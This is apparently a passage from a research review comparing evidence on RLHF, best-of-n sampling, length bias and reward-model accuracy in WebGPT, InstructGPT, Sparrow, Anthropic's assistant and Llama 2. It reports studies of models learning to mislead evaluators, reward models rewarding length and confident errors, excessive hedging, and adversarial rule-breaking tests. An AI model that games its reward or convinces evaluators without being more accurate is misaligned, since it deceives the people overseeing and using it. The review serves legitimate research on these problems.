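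The human news summaries are a weak baseline, since labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to them. Stiennon and colleagues checked 20 of the cases where labelers strongly favored those sentences. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

WebGPT is the only one of these projects with published win rates for reinforcement learning and best-of-n against the same supervised model. WebGPT reads a text version of a web page and replies with commands such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. After browsing, it writes an answer that cites the quotes. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

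Nakano and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on the labelers' browsing sessions using SFT, which they call behavior cloning. They then fitted a reward model to the comparisons and used it either to train the SFT model with PPO or for best-of-n, where each sample included both the browsing and the answer. PPO and best-of-n used the same starting model, reward model and human labels.

At 175B, labelers preferred the best of 64 SFT answers to a single SFT answer 68% of the time, but preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's only 58% of the time. These rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.75 and 0.32, so best-of-64 should beat PPO about 61% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-n gave little benefit over best-of-n alone.

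The highest-scoring of 64 answers gets a better reward model score than a newly sampled answer 98% of the time, but labelers preferred it only 68% of the time. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because two labelers agreed on a comparison only 73% of the time.

The 58% for PPO was measured against a carefully tuned baseline. Nakano and colleagues used human ratings and reward model scores to tune the SFT model's number of training passes and sampling temperature. They write that this tuning alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between SFT and PPO. With a less carefully tuned baseline, they would have reported a bigger gain for reinforcement learning from the same data.

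PPO's gain here is much smaller than InstructGPT's 73.4% against its SFT baseline. One likely reason is that WebGPT's demonstrations, unlike most of InstructGPT's, answered the same kind of question used in the test. But WebGPT also had fewer human judgments and a harder task to learn, so the comparison is only weak evidence about InstructGPT's prompts.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 did better than PPO:

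- It spends about 64 times as much computation on each question.
- It can visit many more websites and judge what it found afterwards.
- It needs no tuning, while PPO has many settings to get right.
- The reward model learned mostly from answers by SFT models and best-of-n, so its scores may have been less reliable for the answers that PPO produced.

The distance each method moved the model from SFT, measured by KL divergence, is consistent with the last reason. Stiennon and colleagues give the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from its starting model as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.2 for $n = 64$. WebGPT's PPO model had moved by about 12 when the researchers stopped training, almost four times as far for less than half the gain in reward. Similarly, the summarization project's 1.3B PPO model moved by 18, while best-of-128 would have moved by 3.9. Stiennon and colleagues also report that labelers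 found PPO and best-of-$n$ summaries with the same average reward about equally good, though they don't show the data.

PPO can still be a reasonable choice for a product because a PPO model writes only one answer per question. Nakano and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps when there is less computation to spend on each reply. They didn't test rejection sampling fine-tuning, which would also have produced a model that answers in one attempt.

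### What the labelers' hours could have bought instead

Nakano and colleagues also report labeling times, which Ouyang and colleagues left out. Writing a demonstration took a labeler about 15 minutes. Comparing two answers still took about 10, because the labeler had to check each claim in both against its sources. The usual argument that judging is much faster than writing therefore barely applies to this task.

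These figures allow a rough estimate of the control that neither project ran, an SFT model trained on demonstrations that cost as much as the comparisons. The 16,000 comparisons used for training took about 2,700 hours. In that time labelers could have written about 10,700 more demonstrations, for a total of about 16,900 instead of 6,200. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the SFT model's reward by about 0.13. Going from 6,200 to 16,900 is 1.44 doublings, so

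$$\Delta \approx 1.44 \times 0.13 \approx 0.19, \qquad \sigma(0.19) \approx 55\%$$

More demonstrations would have produced a model that beats the existing SFT model about 55% of the time. Using comparisons for best-of-64 sampling gave a win rate of 68%. Using them for PPO gave 58%, and the gap between that and 55% could easily be noise.

The estimate assumes that the trend continues past the researchers' largest dataset, and it relies on a reward model's scores, whereas the other two numbers come from people. Still, for a web-browsing model in 2021, the time spent on comparisons was worthwhile mainly because of best-of-n. Labelers' sessions were necessary anyway, since GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without examples.

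### Sparrow's supervised model learned from the winners

DeepMind trained Sparrow's SFT model on replies that human raters had picked as the best of several candidates from its models at each turn of a conversation. The data also included the agent's side of conversations in which raters had tried and failed to make it break a rule. This SFT model is close to the control missing from InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned on the top-ranked answers, and it learned from much of the same human judgment as the reward model.

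Sparrow's base model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. The researchers compared Chinchilla given a prompt showing good behavior, the SFT model, models trained with reinforcement learning, and versions of each that re-rank several candidates. Sparrow started from the SFT model and was then trained with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, with a KL penalty. In use, it generated eight candidate replies, four with search results and four without, and sent the one with the highest combined score.

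Raters chose between a reply from the system under test and replies from two prompted versions of Chinchilla, one that always searched and one that never did. The researchers used three-way choices because raters might otherwise habitually favor answers with evidence or answers without it. Three equally good replies would each win a third of the time, so these preference rates can't be compared directly with the win rates in the other papers.

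Reinforcement learning combined with re-ranking of eight candidates had the highest preference rate, ahead of supervised learning, prompting and re-ranking alone. Re-ranking improved every kind of model. For factual answers given with evidence, raters judged 57% of the SFT model's answers plausible and supported by the evidence, compared with 68% for the reinforcement learning model with two candidates. Each figure has a standard error of about three points.

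Three differences between these two models make it hard to credit reinforcement learning with the whole gain:

- The reinforcement learning model always used re-ranking to decide whether to search, so even its simplest version picked the better of two candidates. The SFT model made that decision by itself and produced one reply.
- Reinforcement learning trained on a set of "Explain Like I'm Five" questions, and half of the 200 opening questions in the preference test came from the same dataset.
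- Its reward included scores for following rules and for being concise, and its practice conversations included hostile questions written by another language model.

The prompted Chinchilla that chose when to search reached 70% on the evidence measure, as high as the reinforcement learning model. The measure covers only answers where the model decided to show evidence, so a model that searches only when a question is easy to look up will score well. Sparrow with all eight candidates reached 78%.

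Combining re-ranking with reinforcement learning worked better than either alone in Sparrow, but barely so in WebGPT. The difference may come from the reward models. DeepMind kept collecting judgments on the latest versions of Sparrow and retraining the reward models on them, which should keep the scores accurate for the replies that reinforcement learning produces. WebGPT's reward model was trained on few such answers. The two projects differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but Anthropic tested the effect of fresh judgments directly.

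### Anthropic's prompted baseline and its fresh data

Crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models, choosing one of two replies at each turn to continue the conversation. When the replies came from two different models, the choice counted as a win for the model that wrote the chosen reply. Bai and colleagues fitted Elo scores to these wins, so a lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%. Because both models continued from the chosen reply, the weaker one often built on text from the stronger one. This probably makes the measured gaps a little smaller than they would be between separate conversations.

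The context-distilled model is the reference point on this scale. Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models to it by a wide margin, and Bai and colleagues compare the gain to that from using a much larger model. The margin would probably have been smaller against a good SFT model, as it was for InstructGPT.

Sampling settings may also have widened the margin. Top-p sampling prevents a model from choosing very unlikely words. Bai and colleagues found that their RLHF models gave better replies without it, so they turned it off for every model in the test, including the context-distilled baseline. The baseline might have lost by less at its own best setting.

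The same crowdworkers supplied the training data and the final judgments. Anthropic's staff checked the quality of the crowdworkers' writing but not whether they agreed with the researchers' choices. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for OpenAI's labelers and researchers on a sample of the summarization comparisons.

Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons in three rounds. The first used replies from the context-distilled model. The second used replies that a reward model trained on the first round had ranked best, usually out of 16. The last round ran for about five weeks, with crowdworkers judging replies from RLHF models that the team replaced roughly every week. They call the first two rounds the static dataset and the weekly process iterated online training.

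| Round | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Weekly RLHF models | 22,000 | 0 |

In Anthropic's headline chart, crowdworkers clearly preferred models trained on all three rounds of data to models trained on the static data. But the newer models also had about 20% more comparisons, a reward model that could read conversations twice as long, and better training settings.

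The researchers ran a second experiment to fix this problem. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first round and another on a mixture of about 15,000 from each round, almost the same total. They then trained a 52B model against each reward model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the one whose reward model was trained on the mixture, so the value of fresh data doesn't come only from having more data.

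The two runs used the same number of comparisons but differed in other ways. Bai and colleagues note that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and that its quality probably improved, so the later comparisons may have been better as well as newer. The training prompts came partly from the comparisons, so the two runs also used different prompts. The comparisons didn't all cost the same either, because crowdworkers said that chatting with the best-of-n models was slower, and Anthropic raised their pay for it.

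The experiment is also weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than its name suggests. A third of the mixture came from best-of-n replies, which need a reward model but no RL, and only another third came from RLHF models. No run combined just the first two rounds, so the results don't show how much of the gain needed reinforcement learning. The finding does support collecting judgments on the best replies available, which a team could do while using best-of-n or fine-tuning on the winners. In comparisons between an SFT model and its RLHF successor, the quality of the judged answers can therefore differ, as well as the number of labels.

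### Rule-breaking and truthfulness

DeepMind's team wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats and not giving financial advice. In each adversarial test, a rater received one rule from a subset of 18, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and judged whether it had. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations. The SFT and reinforcement learning models both broke the rules less often than prompted Chinchilla, so some of the safety gain came without reinforcement learning.

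Reinforcement learning can also make this problem worse. In a separate set of runs, the team trained several versions directly from Chinchilla, without search or re-ranking, and changed only the rewards and the training conversations. Training on preferences alone made raters like the model's replies much more, but the model broke rules more often. Adding either hostile conversations or a reward for following the rules lowered the violation rate, and adding both lowered it most. The version with both was still well ahead of prompted Chinchilla on preference. Bai and colleagues similarly found that models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. An RLHF model can therefore be safer or less safe than an SFT model, depending on what the reward contains.

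Sparrow's re-ranking score has a weakness of its own. It combines the preference score with the estimated probability $r_i$ that the reply keeps each rule:

$$R = \sigma\big(r_{\text{pref}} - \bar{r}_{\text{pref}}\big) \cdot \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

where $\bar{r}_{\text{pref}}$ is the average preference score. Suppose a reply has a 10% chance of keeping one rule and is certain to keep the other 22. The second factor is then $0.1^{1/23}$, or about 0.90, so an almost certain violation costs the reply only a tenth of its score. A reply that is one unit better than average on preference gains 46%. Re-ranking will usually choose the popular rule-breaker over an average reply that breaks nothing. In reinforcement learning the team rescaled the two kinds of reward before adding them, which should give the rules more weight.

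Sparrow did not improve on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from upsetting material. They also suspect that many of the people who supplied preferences had never seen the rules and so sometimes preferred replies that broke them.

Nakano and colleagues tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions. The best WebGPT model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. Every WebGPT model beat every GPT-3 model on both measures. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3's answer was seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT's was that you might cut yourself.

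These scores can't show what human feedback added to SFT, because they compare WebGPT with plain GPT-3. WebGPT had learned from demonstrations, could search the web and chose among up to 64 answers, and any of these could have made it more truthful. The researchers also had people rate WebGPT's answers but used a program to rate GPT-3's, on the grounds that the program's ratings agreed well with people's for GPT-3 but it hadn't been trained on answers like WebGPT's. They cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, which left about 3% of them empty, and empty answers counted as truthful. Testing the SFT model with the same browser would have separated the effect of search from the effect of the reward model.

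### The closest to a controlled comparison

Of the four projects, WebGPT comes nearest to a controlled test of whether reinforcement learning improves a model more than other methods that use the same comparisons. PPO and best-of-64 used the same SFT model, reward model and human labels, and labelers judged both against that SFT model. The main remaining difference is that best-of-64 spends more computation on each answer, which gives it an advantage. Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, after correcting for length, is the clearest test of whether adding RLHF improves an SFT model at all. None of the four teams tested whether collecting comparisons improves a model more than spending the same labeler time on demonstrations, and the estimate from WebGPT's labor figures is only a rough substitute for that test.

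## What labelers reward besides a better answer

People may choose an answer because it is right, but also because it is longer or sounds more confident, and a win rate does not separate these reasons. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization study, length explained about a third of the RLHF model's lead. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish a similar length correction for InstructGPT, whose labelers judged far more varied answers.

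### Short demonstrations

Labelers wrote short demonstrations for InstructGPT, averaging 38 tokens for prompts from labelers and 88 tokens for prompts from customers. The overall average was about 43 tokens, or roughly 32 English words.

SFT teaches a model when to stop as well as what to write, because each demonstration ends with a marker that the model learns to produce where the labeler stopped. Suppose a labeler compares this model's one-line answer with a full paragraph from another model. The labeler will often prefer the paragraph because it looks more thorough, even if the short answer is just as accurate or the paragraph contains a mistake that the labeler misses. Longer demonstrations could have closed the part of the gap that comes from length without any reinforcement learning.

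The 43-token average probably exaggerates the problem, because a model can learn that different prompts call for different lengths. The shortest demonstrations mostly answered labeler-written prompts, while the test used customer prompts, for which the demonstrations were more than twice as long.

The lengths of the models' answers would settle this, but Ouyang and colleagues don't seem to report them. The nearest substitute is five labeler-written prompts for which they print the demonstration beside InstructGPT's answer. These are the word counts of both.

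| Task | Labeler's demonstration | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Find one good and one bad sign in a report on jobs | 20 | 73 |
| Use "serendipity" in a sentence | 14 | 55 |
| Answer three questions about a news story | 56 | 41 |
| Turn a recipe into a shopping list | 9 | 53 |
| Explain the "anxiety lump" people feel under stress | 45 | 99 |

Across the five prompts, InstructGPT wrote 2.2 times as many words as the labeler, and the extra words did not always help. On the jobs report, it wrote that recent job gains were greater than in prior months, but according to the report the pace of gains had slowed. The labeler also made an error, copying 866,000 as 860,000. InstructGPT's shopping list gave amounts for nearly every ingredient, although the recipe gave an amount only for some of the cheese. Five prompts are a small sample, and they compare InstructGPT with a person instead of with the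 SFT model.

A rough calculation shows how much a length difference like this could matter. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, labelers pick one that is twice as long 60% of the time. An equally good answer 2.2 times as long would then win about 61% of the time, by the formula Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. To win 73.4% of the time, as InstructGPT did, answers would have to be almost six times as long. On these assumptions, length would account for a little under half of InstructGPT's reward gap over the SFT model. Labelers' actual preference for length could be weaker or stronger than assumed here.

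The instructions for the final evaluation should have weakened it. Their criteria for helpfulness included not giving "overly long or rambling answers" and not repeating the question. A labeler following them would have marked down the "serendipity" answer, which began by restating the definition in the prompt.

Instructions can also shape what labelers reward. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging arose partly because they instructed labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. On this account, the reward model learned to favor hedging even when the answer is obvious.

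### How much of the reward gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much PPO depends on answer length by training Meta's Llama-7B on three public preference datasets. The first contains comparisons made by WebGPT's labelers. The second pairs answers from Stack Exchange and uses upvotes as the preference. In the third, RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with a prompt that made one of them worse.

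PPO made the answers longer on all three. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from this, the researchers sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared PPO with SFT inside each bucket:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is a model's average reward score in bucket $b$, $n_b$ is the number of answers in that bucket from both models, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The result, the non-length reward gain, is PPO's average reward improvement over SFT when comparing answers of similar length.

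They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored content altogether. An answer of $\ell$ tokens earned

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, which they used for WebGPT, a 100-token answer earns 0.64 whatever it contains. As a further check they drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
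|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT: ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT: PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate against SFT: longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because PPO's answers to the WebGPT questions were so much longer than the SFT model's that few length buckets contained both. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain on that dataset.

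Averaged over the three datasets, the model trained with the length-only reward beat the SFT model exactly as often as the model trained with the learned reward did, about 60% of the time. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about two points, so this test could have missed a small advantage for the learned reward.

The judges rewarded more than length. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers was longer than the answers from length-only PPO, but it did worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, where repetitive padding is improbable, so a model trained to write longer answers is pushed toward adding detail. When they removed the penalty, length-only PPO's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

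The preference for length was much stronger in the reward models than in the data. WebGPT's labelers chose the longer answer only 56% of the time. When the reward model trained on their choices scored eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions, right or wrong, tended to favor the longer answer.

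PPO made answers longer than was useful. In one WebGPT run, a model trained with a rescaled reward wrote 128 tokens on average, compared with 230 under ordinary PPO. Judges preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time, so the extra hundred tokens had raised the reward score without making the answers more attractive.

The Stack Exchange results were more encouraging for RLHF. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, trained a new reward model, and ran PPO again. The resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Human preferences can therefore teach a model something other than length. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data in the same way, the new reward model was right only 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

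All of these win rates come from 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may themselves favor longer answers. PPO's lead over SFT was also much smaller here than in InstructGPT. Singhal and colleagues make a strong case that length, and the detail that comes with it, can produce a win rate of around 60%. It is harder to explain a 73% win rate that way when the judges are human and the reward model was trained on more varied data.

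### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what influences people's overall ratings of an answer. One group of crowdworkers scored answers for quality from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each answer had any of ten kinds of error. The paper then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source text.

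Hosking and colleagues also mixed in answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were off topic but should have been no less factual than the others, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked them as containing more factual errors. The researchers suspect that people's general impression of an answer influences how they judge its details.

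In a second experiment, a hidden instruction told each model to write either cautiously or with authority. The researchers checked 300 of the answers for each kind of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially when the answer sounded confident. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and claimed less.

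Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more confident.

Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Among responses of the same rated quality, people found those from Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, more assertive than the other models' responses, and those from Cohere's Command 52B less assertive. But the two models differ in size, maker and training data, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on human preference scores. The researchers call the finding preliminary. Comparing one model before and after RLHF would test it properly.

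InstructGPT is a reason to doubt that RLHF always pushes models toward confident answers. OpenAI told its labelers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and the trained model hedged too much. Hosking and colleagues think trained and well-paid annotators would reduce the problem. A team using untrained crowdworkers without such instructions, closer to Anthropic's approach, would have more reason to worry about confident errors.

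### When approval rises without accuracy

If labelers miss more errors in some kinds of answers, a model trained on their approval can learn to write more of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in a study of how RLHF affects the quality and detectability of generated text, cite that paper for the claim that RLHF can make errors worse by making models more persuasive to evaluators.

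The concern is easiest to see by splitting approval into its parts. If a share $c$ of answers is correct, and evaluators accept correct answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, then

$$\text{approval} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators accept 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is 65%. If training makes wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators accept 60% of them, approval rises to 75% even though the model gets no more answers right. An ordinary preference test can't distinguish this from a real improvement. Researchers need questions with known answers to detect it, but most of the InstructGPT test prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

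In their own experiment on quality, length and repetition, Xu and Zubiaga compared a base Llama-7B with its SFT and PPO versions. GPT-4 judged each model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a much stronger reference model. The base model won 1.1% of the time, the SFT model 9.4% and the PPO model 20.6%. Converted to reward gaps, SFT gained 2.2 over the base model and PPO added another 0.9. This implies that PPO would beat SFT about 71% of the time, though conversions from such lopsided win rates are unreliable.

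Answers got longer at each step. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the SFT model wrote 35 words about drainage, acidity and compost. The PPO model repeated that answer nearly word for word, then added 50 words about watering and sunlight, which a reader might welcome but the question hadn't asked about.

Xu and Zubiaga also conclude that RLHF made the text more repetitive, based on a drop in the share of distinct word sequences from 0.24 after SFT to 0.18 after PPO. Longer answers probably account for some of that drop, since longer texts reuse common phrases more often. On their other measure, similarity of meaning between answers, the PPO model's answers were slightly more varied than the SFT model's. Their finding that RLHF lengthens answers agrees with Singhal and colleagues' on the same base model, but it is weak evidence about larger models or newer training methods.

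### What the usual replies answer

Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers are often better, and InstructGPT's demonstrations support this, since labelers wrote more than twice as much when the prompt came from a customer. If the SFT model's answers were too short for customers, labelers were right to prefer longer ones. The win rate could then still be a good measure of what people want, but RLHF may not have been necessary, because longer demonstrations might have had the same effect.

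In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labelers still preferred RLHF summaries at equal length. But answers to open-ended requests can vary in length far more than those summaries did, so length could explain more of RLHF's advantage there. Correcting for length also doesn't correct for confidence, since a short summary can still state a wrong claim firmly.

InstructGPT's held-out labelers ranked the models much as the training labelers did. Supporters can also cite this agreement, but both groups may well have shared a preference for thorough or confident answers. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), but as a group they still missed errors that the researchers found.

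OpenAI could have addressed the question of length without collecting new labels, because the regression from the summarization paper would have worked on the ratings in the InstructGPT paper. Long Ouyang was an author of both papers.

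## Reward model accuracy as human data grew

RLHF learns labelers' preferences only through the reward model, so the result depends on how well the reward model predicts them. Papers measure this as accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the human-preferred answer higher. Random scores would be right 50% of the time. Early assistant papers mostly report accuracies between 60% and 75%, and accuracy rose slowly as teams collected more comparisons.

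### How high accuracy can go

Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a second labeler would have done about as well as the models.

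Labeler agreement looks like a ceiling on accuracy, but a reward model can exceed it, because it learns from many labelers and can average out their individual errors. Suppose, as before, that each labeler gives the team's majority preference with probability $q = 0.84$. If the reward model picks the majority's favorite in a share $m$ of comparisons, its accuracy against individual labelers is

$$\text{accuracy} = m\,q + (1-m)(1-q)$$

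A perfect reward model would score 84%. An accuracy of 72.4% implies that $m$ is about 83%, and 69.6% implies about 79%. By this estimate, OpenAI's reward models picked the majority's favorite about as often as a single labeler did, and had about 12 points of accuracy left to gain. The estimate is rough because the true ceiling depends on how disagreement varies between easy and hard pairs.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern. On about 320 test comparisons, their largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than crowdworkers did, even though it was trained only on crowdworkers' judgments.

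### Why the same reward model can score 63% or 80%

Meta collected far more comparisons than OpenAI or Anthropic had. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 1.4 million comparisons, which annotators made in 14 weekly batches while Meta trained successive versions of its chat model. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, which reached 63.2% and 64.5% accuracy respectively on its own held-out comparisons. GPT-4, when asked to choose the better of two answers, reached 58.6% and 58.1%.

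These accuracies are lower than InstructGPT's, but that doesn't mean Meta's reward models are worse. The helpfulness model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 80.0% on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Meta's training data included public datasets, which probably helped, but the difficulty of the pairs matters at least as much. Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred their choice, and accuracy varied greatly with that strength.

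| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model, helpfulness test (%) | Safety model, safety test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| All comparisons | 63.2 | 64.5 |

A reward model has little to predict when annotators can hardly choose between two answers. The share of these near-ties grew sharply over Llama 2's 14 batches of preference data, because both answers came from better and better chat models. This alone can lower accuracy. For example, a reward model that is right on 55% of near-ties and 70% of other pairs would be 65.5% accurate on a test set with 30% near-ties, but 61% accurate on one with 60%.

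Bai and colleagues at Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker chose the weakest available preference, so their test sets should contain fewer near-ties than Meta's. Even so, their final reward model's accuracy fell as the answers improved, from 74% on comparisons between answers from the original context-distilled model to 70% on best-of-n answers and 67% on answers from RLHF models. Accuracies from different papers, or from different stages of one project, therefore can't be ranked against each other. A curve of accuracy against the amount of data is more informative if the test set stays the same.

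### Four growth curves

| | Comparisons | How accuracy grew |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 8,000 to 64,000 | About 1.1 points per doubling |
| Bai and colleagues | Up to about 140,000 | Roughly the same gain for each doubling |
| Touvron and colleagues | 5,561 in the first batch, 1.4 million in total | Still rising at the end |
| *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) | Four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 | Depended on the dataset; 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling on the best |

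Stiennon and colleagues ran the cleanest of the early experiments, on summarization. They trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on different amounts of data. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 added about 3.3. Doubling the size of the reward model added more, about 1.8 points.

Bai and colleagues measured how accuracy grew with data by tracking it during training. Their reward models passed through the data only once, so accuracy halfway through training was roughly what half the data would have achieved. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the data and with each increase in model size, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The pattern was less regular on some datasets, including the summarization comparisons.

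In Meta's experiment, larger reward models did better on the same data, and accuracy had not leveled off by the last batch. More annotation probably would have helped further, as Touvron and colleagues infer from this, but their curve doesn't isolate the effect of data quantity. Later batches also had harder prompts, because Meta had asked annotators to start with simple ones and work up, and answers from newer chat models. The average example, including its prompt and earlier turns, grew from 547 tokens to 1,008.

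Meta held out 1,000 examples from every batch for testing. If the accuracy curve uses that combined test set, a reward model trained on only the first few batches was tested on kinds of answers that were missing from its training data, and part of the later improvement came from adding them. Newer comparisons can help even when their number stays the same, as Anthropic found in an experiment with equal-sized datasets. Shuffling the 14 batches before drawing the curve would have separated the effect of more data from the effect of newer data.

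The 2024 results suggest that the accuracy gained from doubling the data varies between preference datasets. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, accuracy rose two to four times as much per doubling of SafeRLHF, the dataset with the largest gains, as it had per doubling of the summarization data. Larger reward models gained less from each doubling. On RewardBench, a public test with a wider range of tasks, more data didn't always raise the same models' scores and sometimes lowered them.

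### What one more point costs

If accuracy rises by $g$ points for each doubling, a team that starts with $N_0$ comparisons and wants $\Delta a$ more points needs

$$N = N_0 \cdot 2^{\Delta a / g}$$

comparisons in total. Take a team with 65,000 comparisons, about what the summarization project had, that wants three more points. At one point per doubling it needs 520,000 comparisons, or 455,000 new ones. At two points per doubling it needs about 184,000, or 119,000 new ones. If each comparison takes five minutes, that is about 38,000 hours of labeling in the first case and 9,900 in the second, or roughly 19 and 5 people working full time for a year. WebGPT's labelers needed ten minutes, which would double both figures.

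If accuracy rises one point each time the dataset doubles, the first extra point takes 65,000 more comparisons, the second 130,000 and the third 260,000. Meta's last four batches held 55% of all its comparisons but only slightly more than doubled the dataset, so at these rates they were worth one or two points.

Using a bigger reward model is often a cheaper way to gain accuracy than collecting more human data. By the summarization figures, doubling the model's size raises accuracy as much as roughly tripling the data ($2^{1.8/1.1} \approx 3$). But Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175B reward model could be unstable, and used 6B ones instead.

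Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 at 27,540, partly because the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators' in a check of 180 examples. It then collected about 50 times as many comparisons. Any gap in quality between Llama 2's supervised and RLHF versions would therefore partly reflect this difference in the amount of human data.

### From accuracy to a better assistant

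Touvron and colleagues write that, with everything else equal, an improvement in the reward model "can be directly translated into an improvement" in the chat model. Their own results don't isolate that effect. Win rates against ChatGPT rose almost throughout the successive versions, but these differed in their prompts and training samples as well as their reward models, and the last stage added PPO. Meta also found that reward scores rose with people's quality ratings of individual answers. This suggests the scores are sensible, but it doesn't show that a better reward model makes a better assistant.

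A simple case shows how much accuracy might matter. A model writes two answers, and a reward model with accuracy $a$ chooses one. How often does the chosen answer beat a third, fresh answer from the same model? If judges are consistent, the better of two answers beats a fresh one two thirds of the time, and the worse of the two beats it one third of the time. So

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{2}{3}a + \frac{1}{3}(1-a) = \frac{1+a}{3}$$

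At 63% accuracy, the chosen answer wins 54.3% of the time, and at 65% it wins 55%, so each point of accuracy adds a third of a point to the win rate. The formula assumes that errors are equally common on easy and hard pairs. Meta's figures show that they aren't, and a mistake on a near-tie does almost no harm. Touvron and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most. Comparing more candidates or using reinforcement learning would increase the effect of accuracy, but also the influence of the reward model's mistakes.

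### Experiments that change only the reward model

In an indirect test at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues trained chat models of seven sizes against a 52B reward model, then trained the same sizes again, each against a reward model of its own size. The smaller reward models were less accurate, and the chat models trained against them eventually did worse. However, the chat models were evaluated with another 52B reward model, which may tend to score responses the same way as the 52B model used in training.

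In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effect of data size in a controlled experiment, using a model in place of human labelers. They treated InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the truth, or "gold" reward, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, keeping a tenth for testing. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on different amounts of these labels and optimized against the proxies with PPO and best-of-n. Because the gold model can score any answer, they could measure how much optimizing against each proxy improved the gold reward.

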